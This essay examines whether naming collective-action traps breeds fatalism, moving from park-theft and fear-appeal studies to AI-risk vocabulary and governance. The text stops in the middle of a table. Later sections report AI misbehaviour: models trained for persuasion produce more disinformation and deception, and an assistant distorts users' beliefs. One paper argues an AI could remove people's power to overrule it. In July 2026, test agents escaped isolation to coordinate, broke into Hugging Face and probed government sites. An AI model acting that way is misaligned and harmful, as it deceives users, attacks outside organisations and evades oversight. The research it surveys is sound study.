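In the 1990s, signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona told arriving visitors that people stole 14 tons of its fossil wood a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". The signs accurately described a commons being depleted. But in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues suspected that the signs were increasing theft, because a complaint that many people do something also tells readers that it is common.

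They tested this with 2,655 visitors over five weekends on three of the park's paths. They laid out 20 marked pieces of wood on a path and put one of four signs at its start. After two hours, they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. The numbers of stolen pieces below are converted from the paper's percentages.

| Message on the sign | Picture on the sign | Pieces stolen | Share stolen |
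|---|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Three visitors admiring and photographing wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | One visitor admiring and photographing wood | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | One visitor stealing, with a red bar across his hand | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

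Visitors stole more under the "many past visitors" sign (7.92%) than under the other three combined (4.00%). If the signs made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about once in eighty experiments. But the other signs differ from it in several ways, so the cleanest test of imitation is to compare it with the sign about the vast majority, which also describes what other visitors did. The theft rate under that sign was 5.00%. The difference between those two signs was not statistically significant, and chance would produce one as large about one time in six.

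The calculation also treats each piece of wood as independent evidence. One family could have taken several of the 19 pieces, and each sign stood on a path for only 12 or 15 two-hour periods. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a plain prohibition works than that a gloomy description backfires.

### The missing comparison

All four groups saw a sign, so the published results cannot show whether describing the thefts was worse than having no sign. Yet the experiment is famous for showing that it was worse. Isegoria's blog post *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* (2009) quotes a passage from the popular book *Yes!*, which Cialdini co-wrote, that puts theft at 2.92% of the pieces when there was no sign. By that figure, the "many past visitors" sign almost tripled theft. A caption in a Macmillan textbook makes the same comparison without the number and credits a 2003 article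 by Cialdini.

The figure's origin is unclear. *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (Cialdini, 2003) warned of the general danger. Its account of the experiment, as reprinted in *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors*, gives 7.92% and 1.67% but no rate for a path without a sign. In *Testimony to the Subcommittee on Research and Science Education*, Cialdini (2007) told members of Congress that visitors who passed the picture of three thieves became over twice as likely to steal "than before", and those who passed the lone thief nearly half as likely.

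These ratios fit a starting rate of 2.92%, which is also what 7 pieces out of 240 would give, so somebody probably did count thefts without a sign. But "before" suggests that they counted at another time, when the weather or the mix of visitors may have been different. If the figure is comparable with the others, theft would have been higher under three of the four signs than with no sign. Imitation cannot explain that, because one of those three signs said that the vast majority of visitors leave the wood alone.

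A similar experiment did include paths with no added sign. The Forest Service researcher Patricia Winter filmed 2,838 hikers on four trails among the giant sequoias of California, where leaving the path damages the vegetation. According to *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors*, 5.1% of hikers left the path when a sign asked them not to, 18.7% when a sign told them that many past visitors had, and 30.9% when there was no added sign. Far fewer hikers left the path with the "many past visitors" sign than with no added sign, even though Winter (2006) reports in *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking* that it was the least effective of the four messages she tried.

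Both results could be right if the signs taught hikers something that visitors to the Petrified Forest already knew. Hikers may not have realised that walking off a path harms trees, and learning this from the sign may have outweighed learning that others did it. Rangers and signs had already told visitors to the Petrified Forest not to take wood, so the main thing they learned from another sign was that other people took it. On this reading, describing bad behaviour does most harm where people already know the behaviour is wrong and learn only how common it is. Many people in structural traps are in that position, including skippers, who know what overfishing does.

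People do not always imitate bad examples either. Kortenkamp, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *DANGER! NO HIKING! Risky hiking decisions, framing of normative warning messages*, asked 198 students how likely they would be to take a risky hike after seeing various warnings. Negatively worded signs about what other people do worked best. The students were only imagining the hike, but its danger fell on the hiker, whereas a person who takes a piece of wood bears almost none of the loss.

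### What the thieves thought

Cialdini told Congress that one of his students visited the park with his fiancée, the most honest person he knew. She read the sign about the 14 tons and whispered, "We'd better get ours now." She was neither imitating others nor despairing; she had learned that the wood was running out and wanted some before it was gone. The depositors in Merton's bank reasoned the same way.

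Interviews with thieves suggest that they rationalised what they did. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, a thesis based on research in the park, found that most thefts were not thoughtless. The thieves' main excuse was that their piece was too small to do any harm. Most had taken in the warnings but thought they applied to larger pieces, and did not regard picking up a chip as stealing. Lloyd's peasants were in a similar position, because they could not notice the effect of one more beast on the common.

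The thesis also tested a sign that directly answered the excuse. It told visitors that 99% of people did not steal but that the other 1% would empty the park in 15 years. It also showed photographs of the wood disappearing, mentioned a fine of at least $275, and had a mirror so that readers would see themselves. About 1.4% of visitors stole on days with the sign, compared with 2.1% on days without it. A signed pledge and a volunteer in uniform worked equally well. A sign can therefore describe a trap, forecast ruin and still reduce the damage, although nobody can say which parts of this one reduced the theft.

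The park's managers kept their own sign after hearing Cialdini's results, because visitors had told rangers that learning about the thefts would make them less likely to steal. According to Sevigny (2018), in *Earth Notes*, the managers eventually changed their minds because the paleontologist Bill Parker and the archivist Scott Williams tracked down 200 photographs going back to the 1880s, took new ones from the same spots, and found that the wood had hardly moved in a century. Staff took down the signs about rampant theft and now tell visitors that most people do the right thing.

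The old figure of 14 tons a year was never very plausible. Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting Arizona's Petrified Forest Can Be as Easy as Taking a Hike* reports that rangers catch 1 to 2% of visitors taking chips. With about a million visitors a year, each thief would have had to take between 0.6 and 1.3 kilograms, which is a lot for a small piece. The park had also displayed letters from repentant thieves, and some visitors took wood just to mail it back and see their own letters on the board.

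Park staff could correct their sign because most visitors do leave the wood, and a hotel can also appeal to what other people do. *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors* describes an experiment in which 41% of hotel guests reused their towels when a card invited them to join their fellow citizens in doing so, against about 31% when the card appealed to the environment or to future generations. Someone writing about a structural trap usually cannot honestly say that most people hold back, because the trap consists of most people not holding back. The nearest true statement may be that most people would hold back if others did.

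Cialdini testified that it makes sense to stress how widespread a problem is when addressing policymakers, because they give resources to the abuses that seem most common. The risk of imitation arises when the same message reaches the people whose behaviour is the problem. He offered no experiment on policymakers, but the distinction is sensible for a schoolteacher whose article will reach both the council and the herders. It helps less with AI, because a company's executives may read the same paper as the officials who regulate them.

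### Doom and trees

The researchers at the Petrified Forest did not measure hopelessness. Climate researchers have come closer by testing messages that stress how bad things are and then asking people to make an effort. In the largest trial, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change will do. Afterwards participants said whether they believed in climate change, which policies they supported and whether they would share a sentence about eating less meat and dairy. They could also plant real trees by searching dull pages of numbers for the right ones.

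The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by about 12%. No message increased tree planting, and about half of the messages reduced it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of interventions, describes the gloomy message as having backfired on behaviour. The message strengthened the first of the four links but did not increase the action that was supposed to follow.

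This may be good evidence for critics of naming, but despair is only one possible explanation. Messages unrelated to doom also reduced planting, so participants may have lost patience after an exercise and wanted to finish the survey. Lazarsfeld and Merton would suggest that sharing the message had satisfied participants' consciences. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations from despair. Its effects were also generally small and largely limited to people who already accepted climate change.

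Smaller studies have found mixed effects on effort. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity in shaping behavioural spillovers* (2024), people who had read about the costs of inaction were no more willing to do a picture-categorising task than people who had read neutral information, and were slightly less willing when the researchers pooled all their studies. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) instead reports some evidence that gloomy framing made people more willing to exert effort against climate change. The safest reading is that gloomy framing has little effect on effort either way, at least within the hour.

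*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (2026) tested whether people could be protected against hopeless messages by explaining beforehand how such messages manipulate opinion. The explanation made people better at telling doom headlines from ordinary ones, and somewhat more likely to dislike or flag the doom headlines. People who judged the doom headlines more manipulative also had weaker intentions to act on climate change, and the paper suggests that doom messaging may undermine action. But the researchers did not assign those judgements at random, and people with little interest in climate action may be quicker to call any alarming headline manipulative. People who think a headline is manipulative are also unlikely to have been persuaded by it that the situation is hopeless, so hopelessness may not explain their weaker intentions.

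### Fear with and without advice

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer, and many of their experiments vary whether the message also tells people what to do. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do what it recommended or that doing it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Someone who got the frightening message would score higher on these outcomes than someone who did not about 62% of the time with the assurance and 56% without it. The review found no circumstances in which frightening messages made these outcomes worse.

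This is the best single piece of evidence against a general fear of fatalism, and it also gives the conditional view some support. It counts against the strict version of that view, in which a name without a remedy achieves nothing, because 0.21 is small but not zero. However, the review averaged what people said with what they did. A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied the threat and the assurance separately and then measured behaviour, and it found only six. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also had reason to think they could do something about it. A 2000 review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear with little assurance produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying that the danger was real, which is closer to rationalisation than to despair.

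These results are hard to apply to structural risks because the advice in them is usually something one person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated. A vaccinated person is safer whatever the neighbours do, but a herder who removes his extra cow loses 0.85 and saves very little grass. The equivalent assurance for him would be that a charge on animals has worked in other villages and that the council might pass one. The health experiments did not test assurances of that sort. An essay that ends without any remedy is probably more like the messages without assurance, so it should have a weak effect on what people think and perhaps none on what they do.

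### Systems that people cannot leave

People may also come to accept a trap. In 2010 the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay published three small experiments in which some participants read that their country would be difficult to leave. These participants defended their country more strongly than the others did, even on subjects unrelated to emigration, such as inequality between men and women. Laurin and her colleagues interpreted this as motivated thinking, in which people who are stuck with a system prefer to believe it is a good one.

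If the same happens to readers of *Meditations on Moloch*, they may become less inclined to see the competition as wrong. That would be worse than discouragement in one way, because a discouraged person still wants the remedy. But Alexander's readers also learn that everybody in the trap hates it, which could weaken any wish to defend the trap. The participants in these experiments read nothing like that about their country. The experiments also measured only opinions, not actions.

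In a later article, published in 2012, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force and others that there was still a small chance it would not. Those who thought it was certain came to like the limit more, while those who saw a chance of avoiding it liked it less. Readers of an essay on structural risk may likewise object to a danger while it looks avoidable but find reasons to accept it once it looks settled. A writer who thinks there is a 5% chance of escape therefore has a practical reason, as well as an honest one, to say 5% and not "impossible".

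### Students of the dilemma

These experiments exposed people to a message for a few minutes, but economics students hear for months how sensible individuals produce bad collective results, often with the prisoner's dilemma as the example. In a 1993 article on whether studying economics inhibits cooperation, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that when Cornell students played a prisoner's dilemma for money, about 60% of economics majors defected, against 39% of other students. Students generally cooperated more as they approached graduation, but economics students showed little of this increase.

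Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, so Frank and his colleagues asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of money, or tell a supplier that it had billed them for too few computers. Answers became more cynical over the term in an economics class taught by a game theorist than in an astronomy class. The change was weaker in an economics class whose teacher specialised in development. The difference between the economics classes could reflect how much time each spent on the prisoner's dilemma, but they also had different teachers and students, and answers on a form may not match how students would act.

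Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen answered in 1996 by leaving envelopes, each containing $10, in university classrooms. Students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. The result makes it harder to believe that studying economics had made students much less honest, though with only a few dozen envelopes in each group it doesn't show that they were more honest.

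Larger studies used donations. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied the University of Zurich, where students decide every term whether to pay a few francs into two funds for fellow students. They reported in 2003 that some economics students, mainly those in business, gave less from the beginning, and that the gap did not grow with their training. In 2011 Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose reported that economics majors at the University of Washington also gave less from the start and that their courses did not change this, but that students in other subjects became less generous after taking an economics class.

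The Washington result is the most relevant to people who write for the public, because students who take one course resemble general readers more than majors do. If a course does change these students, it probably teaches them that self-interest is normal and expected. Acting on that lesson is closer to imitating others or using an excuse than to giving up. None of these studies measured whether students thought cooperation was hopeless. They also leave out a possible benefit. The same courses teach taxes and quotas, so a student who gives less to a fund may still become a voter who understands why the herders need a charge.

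### A dispute about "tipping points"

Climate scientists have debated whether one of their terms has this kind of side effect. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself, as when an ice sheet keeps shrinking even if warming stops. In *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (*Nature Climate Change*, December 2024), Robert Kopp and colleagues argued that the term lumps together very different processes and that the thresholds are too uncertain and abstract to motivate people or serve as policy goals. They also argued that the term encourages people to confuse the physical system with targets that governments chose, such as 1.5°C of warming. They wanted more specific language for each process.

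That confusion could make people fatalistic. Suppose each tenth of a degree of warming does 10 units of damage. Preventing a tenth then avoids 10 units of damage whether the world is at 1.4°C or 1.6°C. But if people believe that all the damage comes from crossing 1.5°C, preventing a tenth will seem vital just before that point and worthless just after it. A warning meant to create urgency would then give them a reason to stop trying once warming passes 1.5°C.

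Supporters of the term point out that some parts of the climate probably have thresholds, and that leaving them out would make gradual warming sound safer than it is. Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter, who led the *Global Tipping Points Report* of 2023, also applies the idea to changes that people want. If electric cars become cheaper than petrol cars, for instance, sales can drive costs down further without more subsidy. Used this way, the term suggests a kind of remedy, since a temporary push from governments may be enough.

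Kopp and his colleagues used several social science theories to argue that the term would fail to motivate people. Their argument is a reason to test the term, but it isn't evidence that readers give up. A useful test would give one group a forecast with a threshold, a second group a forecast of the same damage spread evenly, and a third group the threshold forecast with an account of what action could still achieve after the threshold is crossed. The researchers would then ask each group how likely they think it is that action will help, and offer them some dull pages of numbers to work through.

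## Names for structural AI risk and what followed them

Nobody seems to have run a test like that on the vocabulary of structural AI risk, so we have to trace its effects through essays, laws and company announcements. "Moloch", the most vivid of the names, has stayed mostly in podcasts, blogs and a few research papers. Governments often use "race" and "systemic risk", but seldom to describe a trap they want to escape. "Gradual disempowerment" is too new for anyone to know how widely it will spread.

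### "Moloch"

Alexander's term "Moloch" reached a much larger audience through the campaign for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training their strongest AI systems for six months. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, discussed the request on Lex Fridman's podcast, where "Moloch" came up several times, according to Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023). The blogger had found the idea difficult at first and wrote the post to explain it to himself. That November Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that in popular culture the name had come to mean incentives that push competitors towards short-term goals and leave everyone worse off. Mogi's *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom* applies it to social media and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

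Specialists in AI governance had less to learn from the name. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, asks what they could gain from theorists who trace several global dangers to Moloch. He finds the Moloch idea useful but already well known in the field, which he attributes to the influence of Alexander's blog and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alexander's essay borrows from Bostrom, so these specialists would probably have encountered the idea without the name.

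Wilberg also objects that the essay's fourteen examples have no single dynamic in common. He finds perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection, and says that only some examples combine all three. These dynamics need different remedies, so someone who has learned only that they are all Moloch doesn't yet know which remedy to ask for. If scientists publish unreliable findings because journals reward surprising ones, the journals can change what they reward. In an arms race, each side needs to know that the other has stopped, so the remedy is an agreement with inspections. Selection is harder to deal with, because firms that keep a promise may go bankrupt and leave the market to firms that never made it.

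*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a research paper that borrowed the name, shows how this can mislead. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Twenty characters played by another AI model served as the audience and chose between two versions of each message. The researchers trained the writer on the winning version and, in a variant, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

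Training usually made the messages both more persuasive and more harmful. In the most striking case, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. In the other two, Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell (from 7.78% to 5.53% with one of the methods). The paper's summary makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the gain came from one training method and the rise from the other. Where sales improved by 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

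El and Zou describe the result as a possible race to the bottom, but no rival responded to what the model did. The model's drafts competed only with each other for an audience's approval. In Wilberg's terms, this is a perverse incentive, not a race. Alexander's essay appears in a footnote that explains the paper's title, and a different title would not have changed the result. The borrowed name may still lead readers to think an experiment has demonstrated his whole argument.

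*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is the most thorough reply to the essay's pessimism. He traces that pessimism to a hidden assumption of perfect competition, the economist's model of a market with many sellers, identical goods, free entry and full information. In such a market, price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so a seller who spends money on anything else he values loses his customers. Mowshowitz argues from Alexander's own examples that most of life isn't like that. He points out that coffee doesn't regularly contain poison, most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike.

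These examples show that "competition destroys what we value" is a poor forecast for most situations most of the time. They don't refute Alexander, who feared what technology would do later. Mowshowitz also reports that many people speak as if the destruction had already happened, and that some respond to predictions of doom by wishing for death. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the fatalism that critics of naming expect. He then asks how people have resisted these pressures for so long, a question that could lead to remedies.

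He is not optimistic about advanced AI, and writes that saying "not today" will not work against an artificial general intelligence. But until one exists, his argument should apply to the companies trying to build it. Only a handful of companies lead the field, their products differ, and newcomers need billions of dollars to compete. Companies in such a market normally have some money and time to spare, so the economics does not support a company's claim that competition leaves it no room for caution.

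### "Race"

Politicians spoke of a race in AI before researchers worried about the word. In summer 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the field by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge responded with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which separates the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make rivals less willing to cooperate, even if no race was under way. It could also help start a real race, which might end in conflict or leave the winner with too much power. They proposed describing AI as a shared priority for the common good.

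Governments did not take the advice. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*, which compared the task to the space race and recommended fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres. "Race" has therefore gone further along the four links than any other name here. Unlike "Moloch", it also comes with an obvious remedy, going faster. Under the conditional view that is an advantage, but this remedy may make the danger worse.

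It is harder to show that the word changed the decisions. American companies had plenty of commercial reasons to want data centres and fewer rules, and officials had military reasons to want a lead over China. The best evidence for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning would be a government that neglected safety because it believed in a race that didn't exist. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little sign of the Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first that American advocates of speed described. If he was right, the talk in Washington fits the warning. But outsiders can't see everything Beijing does, and Chinese companies were competing hard with American ones in any case.

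Talk of a race doesn't make cooperation impossible either. In September 2026, the US and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents and on further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two countries reached this agreement even though President Trump said around the same time that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". However, a channel for discussing incidents is much easier to agree on than a slower pace.

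### "Gradual disempowerment"

The phrase "gradual disempowerment" dates from January 2025. Within weeks, The Decoder's *Study warns* reported the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and its proposed remedies. The wider public was slower to notice, and in October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* still introduced the idea as unfamiliar. It quoted Jay Chooi, whose company measures what robots can do. He put gradual disempowerment at the top of his list of dangers and said that "a lot of people feel very powerless" about it because solving it would take a society-wide effort.

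In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post from February 2025, Kulveit explained the slow start by writing that people he talked to tended to avoid the argument instead of answering it. Someone who hears that workers will lose their economic power says that the state will tax the machines and share out the money. Told that such a state would have less reason to listen to its citizens, the same person turns to culture or consumer power. Each answer depends on a system that *Gradual Disempowerment* expects to weaken too. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another shell. Other listeners, he says, seem to flinch from the thought or leave the problem to future AI systems.

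This may well be true of some listeners, but it is a risky theory to hold about one's critics, because disagreement can look much like flinching. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, read the paper closely and was not persuaded. He argues that if machines earn all the income, it goes to their owners, who are people. Most people might then lose influence while a few gain an enormous amount. Owners would also remain the customers for whatever culture the machines produced. Davidson thinks everybody would lose out only if the AI systems also failed to do what their owners wanted, a danger researchers already study as misalignment. He guesses that universal disempowerment with obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks people could respond to the process as it unfolded, because it would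 be gradual.

Kulveit replied that ownership is only as good as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep a title long after they lose the power that went with it. Britain's tax authority descends from medieval customs collectors and still works in the king's name, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded in the struggle over it.

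This dispute affects which remedy the name should suggest. If Davidson is right, "gradual disempowerment" covers problems that already have names, and one of them has identifiable culprits. Describing the concentration of power as unintended drift would then help the executives and officials who benefit from it. If Kulveit is right, laws aimed at those people would leave the pressures on their successors unchanged.

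The paper had recommended measuring how much influence people still have, and some researchers have tried. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but at that rate a service handling ten million conversations a day could have up to ten thousand severe cases daily. They were more common in personal matters such as relationships, and users tended to rate conversations that showed signs of distortion more highly.

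That is useful, but it concerns individuals, and a society could lose control of its economy without anyone having a harmful conversation. *Who's in Charge?* itself calls gradual disempowerment a more permanent and structural condition. It suggests that competition at work could connect the two. If teams of people and AI assistants displace people working alone, and the assistants subtly change the values in the work, important decisions could drift from what people would have chosen.

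Other attempts are more theoretical. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for a person who relies on an AI adviser. The index is the value of what she could have achieved without the adviser minus the value of what she can expect to achieve now, both judged by her original goals. If those values are 70 and 55, the index is 15. The paper leaves for future work the case in which the adviser changes her goals. That case is important to Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that AI will come to dominate culture.

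*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) estimates how many years institutions have before their decline becomes irreversible. It assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity a year, and supports this figure with studies of outsourcing and of people who rely on AI. One of those studies measured a loss of skill of 10 to 15% a month. Losing 10% a month would compound to about 72% over a year, so the evidence could just as easily support a much faster decline. The paper also tries annual rates from 3 to 15%, but its forecasts still depend on numbers that nobody measured in those institutions.

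Researchers have also questioned whether the danger requires competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system designed to promote human welfare could find it rational to remove people's ability to overrule it, even without rivals. If so, the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe has at least one cause that is not structural, and a treaty to slow competition wouldn't prevent it. In June 2026, almost a year and a half after the phrase appeared, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still called for research to produce a formal framework that clearly defines it.

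The name has therefore had a considerable effect at the first link, among researchers, but officials met the idea without it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts wrote for some thirty governments, came out in the same week of January 2025 as Kulveit's paper. It distinguishes an active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control of them, from a passive one, in which people hand over decisions and stop overseeing them. The passive kind is close to gradual disempowerment. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a research institute that often advises the American government, describes a model of how people could lose the power to decide. His terms are disenfranchisement, "AI enfranchisement" and "agenda control", in which AI decides which options people see. He suggests measuring how often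 people overrule an AI system's recommendation and how much time they have to decide, which a ministry could do without knowing Kulveit's phrase.

### "Systemic risk" and the reports that leave it out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal force to a term that sounds structural, "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and can spread widely enough to affect the whole market or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The accompanying code of practice names four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

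"Systemic" here refers mainly to how far the harm could spread, not how it arises. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if it stays about the same when one company behaves differently. The Act is based on the opposite assumption, that a provider can reduce the risk by managing its own model. Lawyers may have good reasons for this, since a regulator can inspect a model and fine its maker but cannot fine a competitive market. Still, the use of "systemic risk" in European law does not mean that legislators have taken up the structural argument.

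The remedy still has a structural effect. Every provider whose model meets the test has the same duties if it wants to sell in Europe, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage against a careless one. This works like the village charge that applied to every herder, and nobody has to mention the trap for it to work. It doesn't address competition between states, and it can do little about a company that develops a powerful model but doesn't offer it in Europe.

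Congress has passed no comparable law in the United States, but state committees have written some of the more revealing official documents. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from all 18 states whose committees had published one, and compared the risks mentioned with those in 65 research papers and other documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
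|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 5% |

The 5 per cent figure represents one report out of 18, so the gap on competitive dynamics could be due to chance. The gap on human agency is large enough that it probably isn't. The comparison also favours the researchers, because the works in the collection were written to classify risks, while the committees had wider tasks.

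Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the committees treated harms as individual rather than systemic. When the reports discussed biased systems, for example, they mostly recommended assessing each model and overlooked the institutions that had produced the biased data. They also presented AI as unavoidable and hardly considered slowing or refusing its adoption. New Jersey's committee wrote that "the longer the State takes to expand adoption, the harder it will become". Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth or competitiveness as a reason for the committee's work, and Arkansas wanted to remain at the forefront of innovation. So the committees mostly treated competition as a reason to adopt AI quickly.

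Most of the reports date from 2023 and 2024, before Kulveit's paper, so they can't show the effect of the term "gradual disempowerment", but the terms "Moloch" and "race" had been available for years. The committees heard mainly from industry, government and universities. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies, which have little reason to warn a state that everyone is adopting their products too fast.

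### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A different name for the dangers of AI, "risk of extinction from AI", did reach heads of government quickly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?* that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. They also see the same thinking in SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

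Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many speculative claims and little about companies, infrastructure or politics. They worry that such talk draws attention and money away from existing harms, such as dependence on a few large companies. They want researchers to study the structural conditions under which people build and use AI. They object to the name "existential risk" partly because it distracts from structural description, so they agree with Kulveit in at least one respect.

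Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States, they showed some people headlines about catastrophic risks and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern.

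This is good evidence that a person can worry about both extinction and present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. If a committee holds ten hearings on AI and gives four to extinction, present harms get six, however worried its members are about them. Measuring this crowding out would require counting hearings, grants and inspectors before and after the talk of extinction began.

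Descriptions of AI may also influence AI systems, which learn from text that people publish. This risk concerns how machines behave, and doesn't depend on people losing heart or imitating each other. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion about AI misbehaving. Models trained on more of this discussion chose misaligned actions more often in tests, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training for helpfulness weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small, the researchers added much of the text artificially, and choices in a test may not carry over to real use. The result gives developers a reason to select their training data carefully, but it is a rather weak reason for people to stop writing about risks.

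### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. By mid-September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that the industry had to control its pace.

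This is the best available case for judging whether structural vocabulary changes decisions, since the companies involved published their reasons. They attributed their pauses to incidents. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training. OpenAI paused again in September, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked that pause to agents that had probed government websites. A company would take these steps after any kind of accident, so they can be explained without a theory of competition.

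On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI across the industry. That trend had worried Anthropic before the July attack. In June it had published *When AI builds itself*, which said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that.

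A structural account would predict that division. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind its rivals, but it could lose its position if it alone slowed down. Amodei evidently understood the trap. But an executive with powerful competitors would see it without reading an essay, so his understanding doesn't show that the vocabulary made a difference.

Comparing the summer with earlier moments gives a better idea of what did.

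| Date | Were terms like "race" in circulation? | Had the companies' own systems recently broken into other organisations? | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes, and the pause letter described an "out-of-control race" | No | No leading laboratory paused in response |
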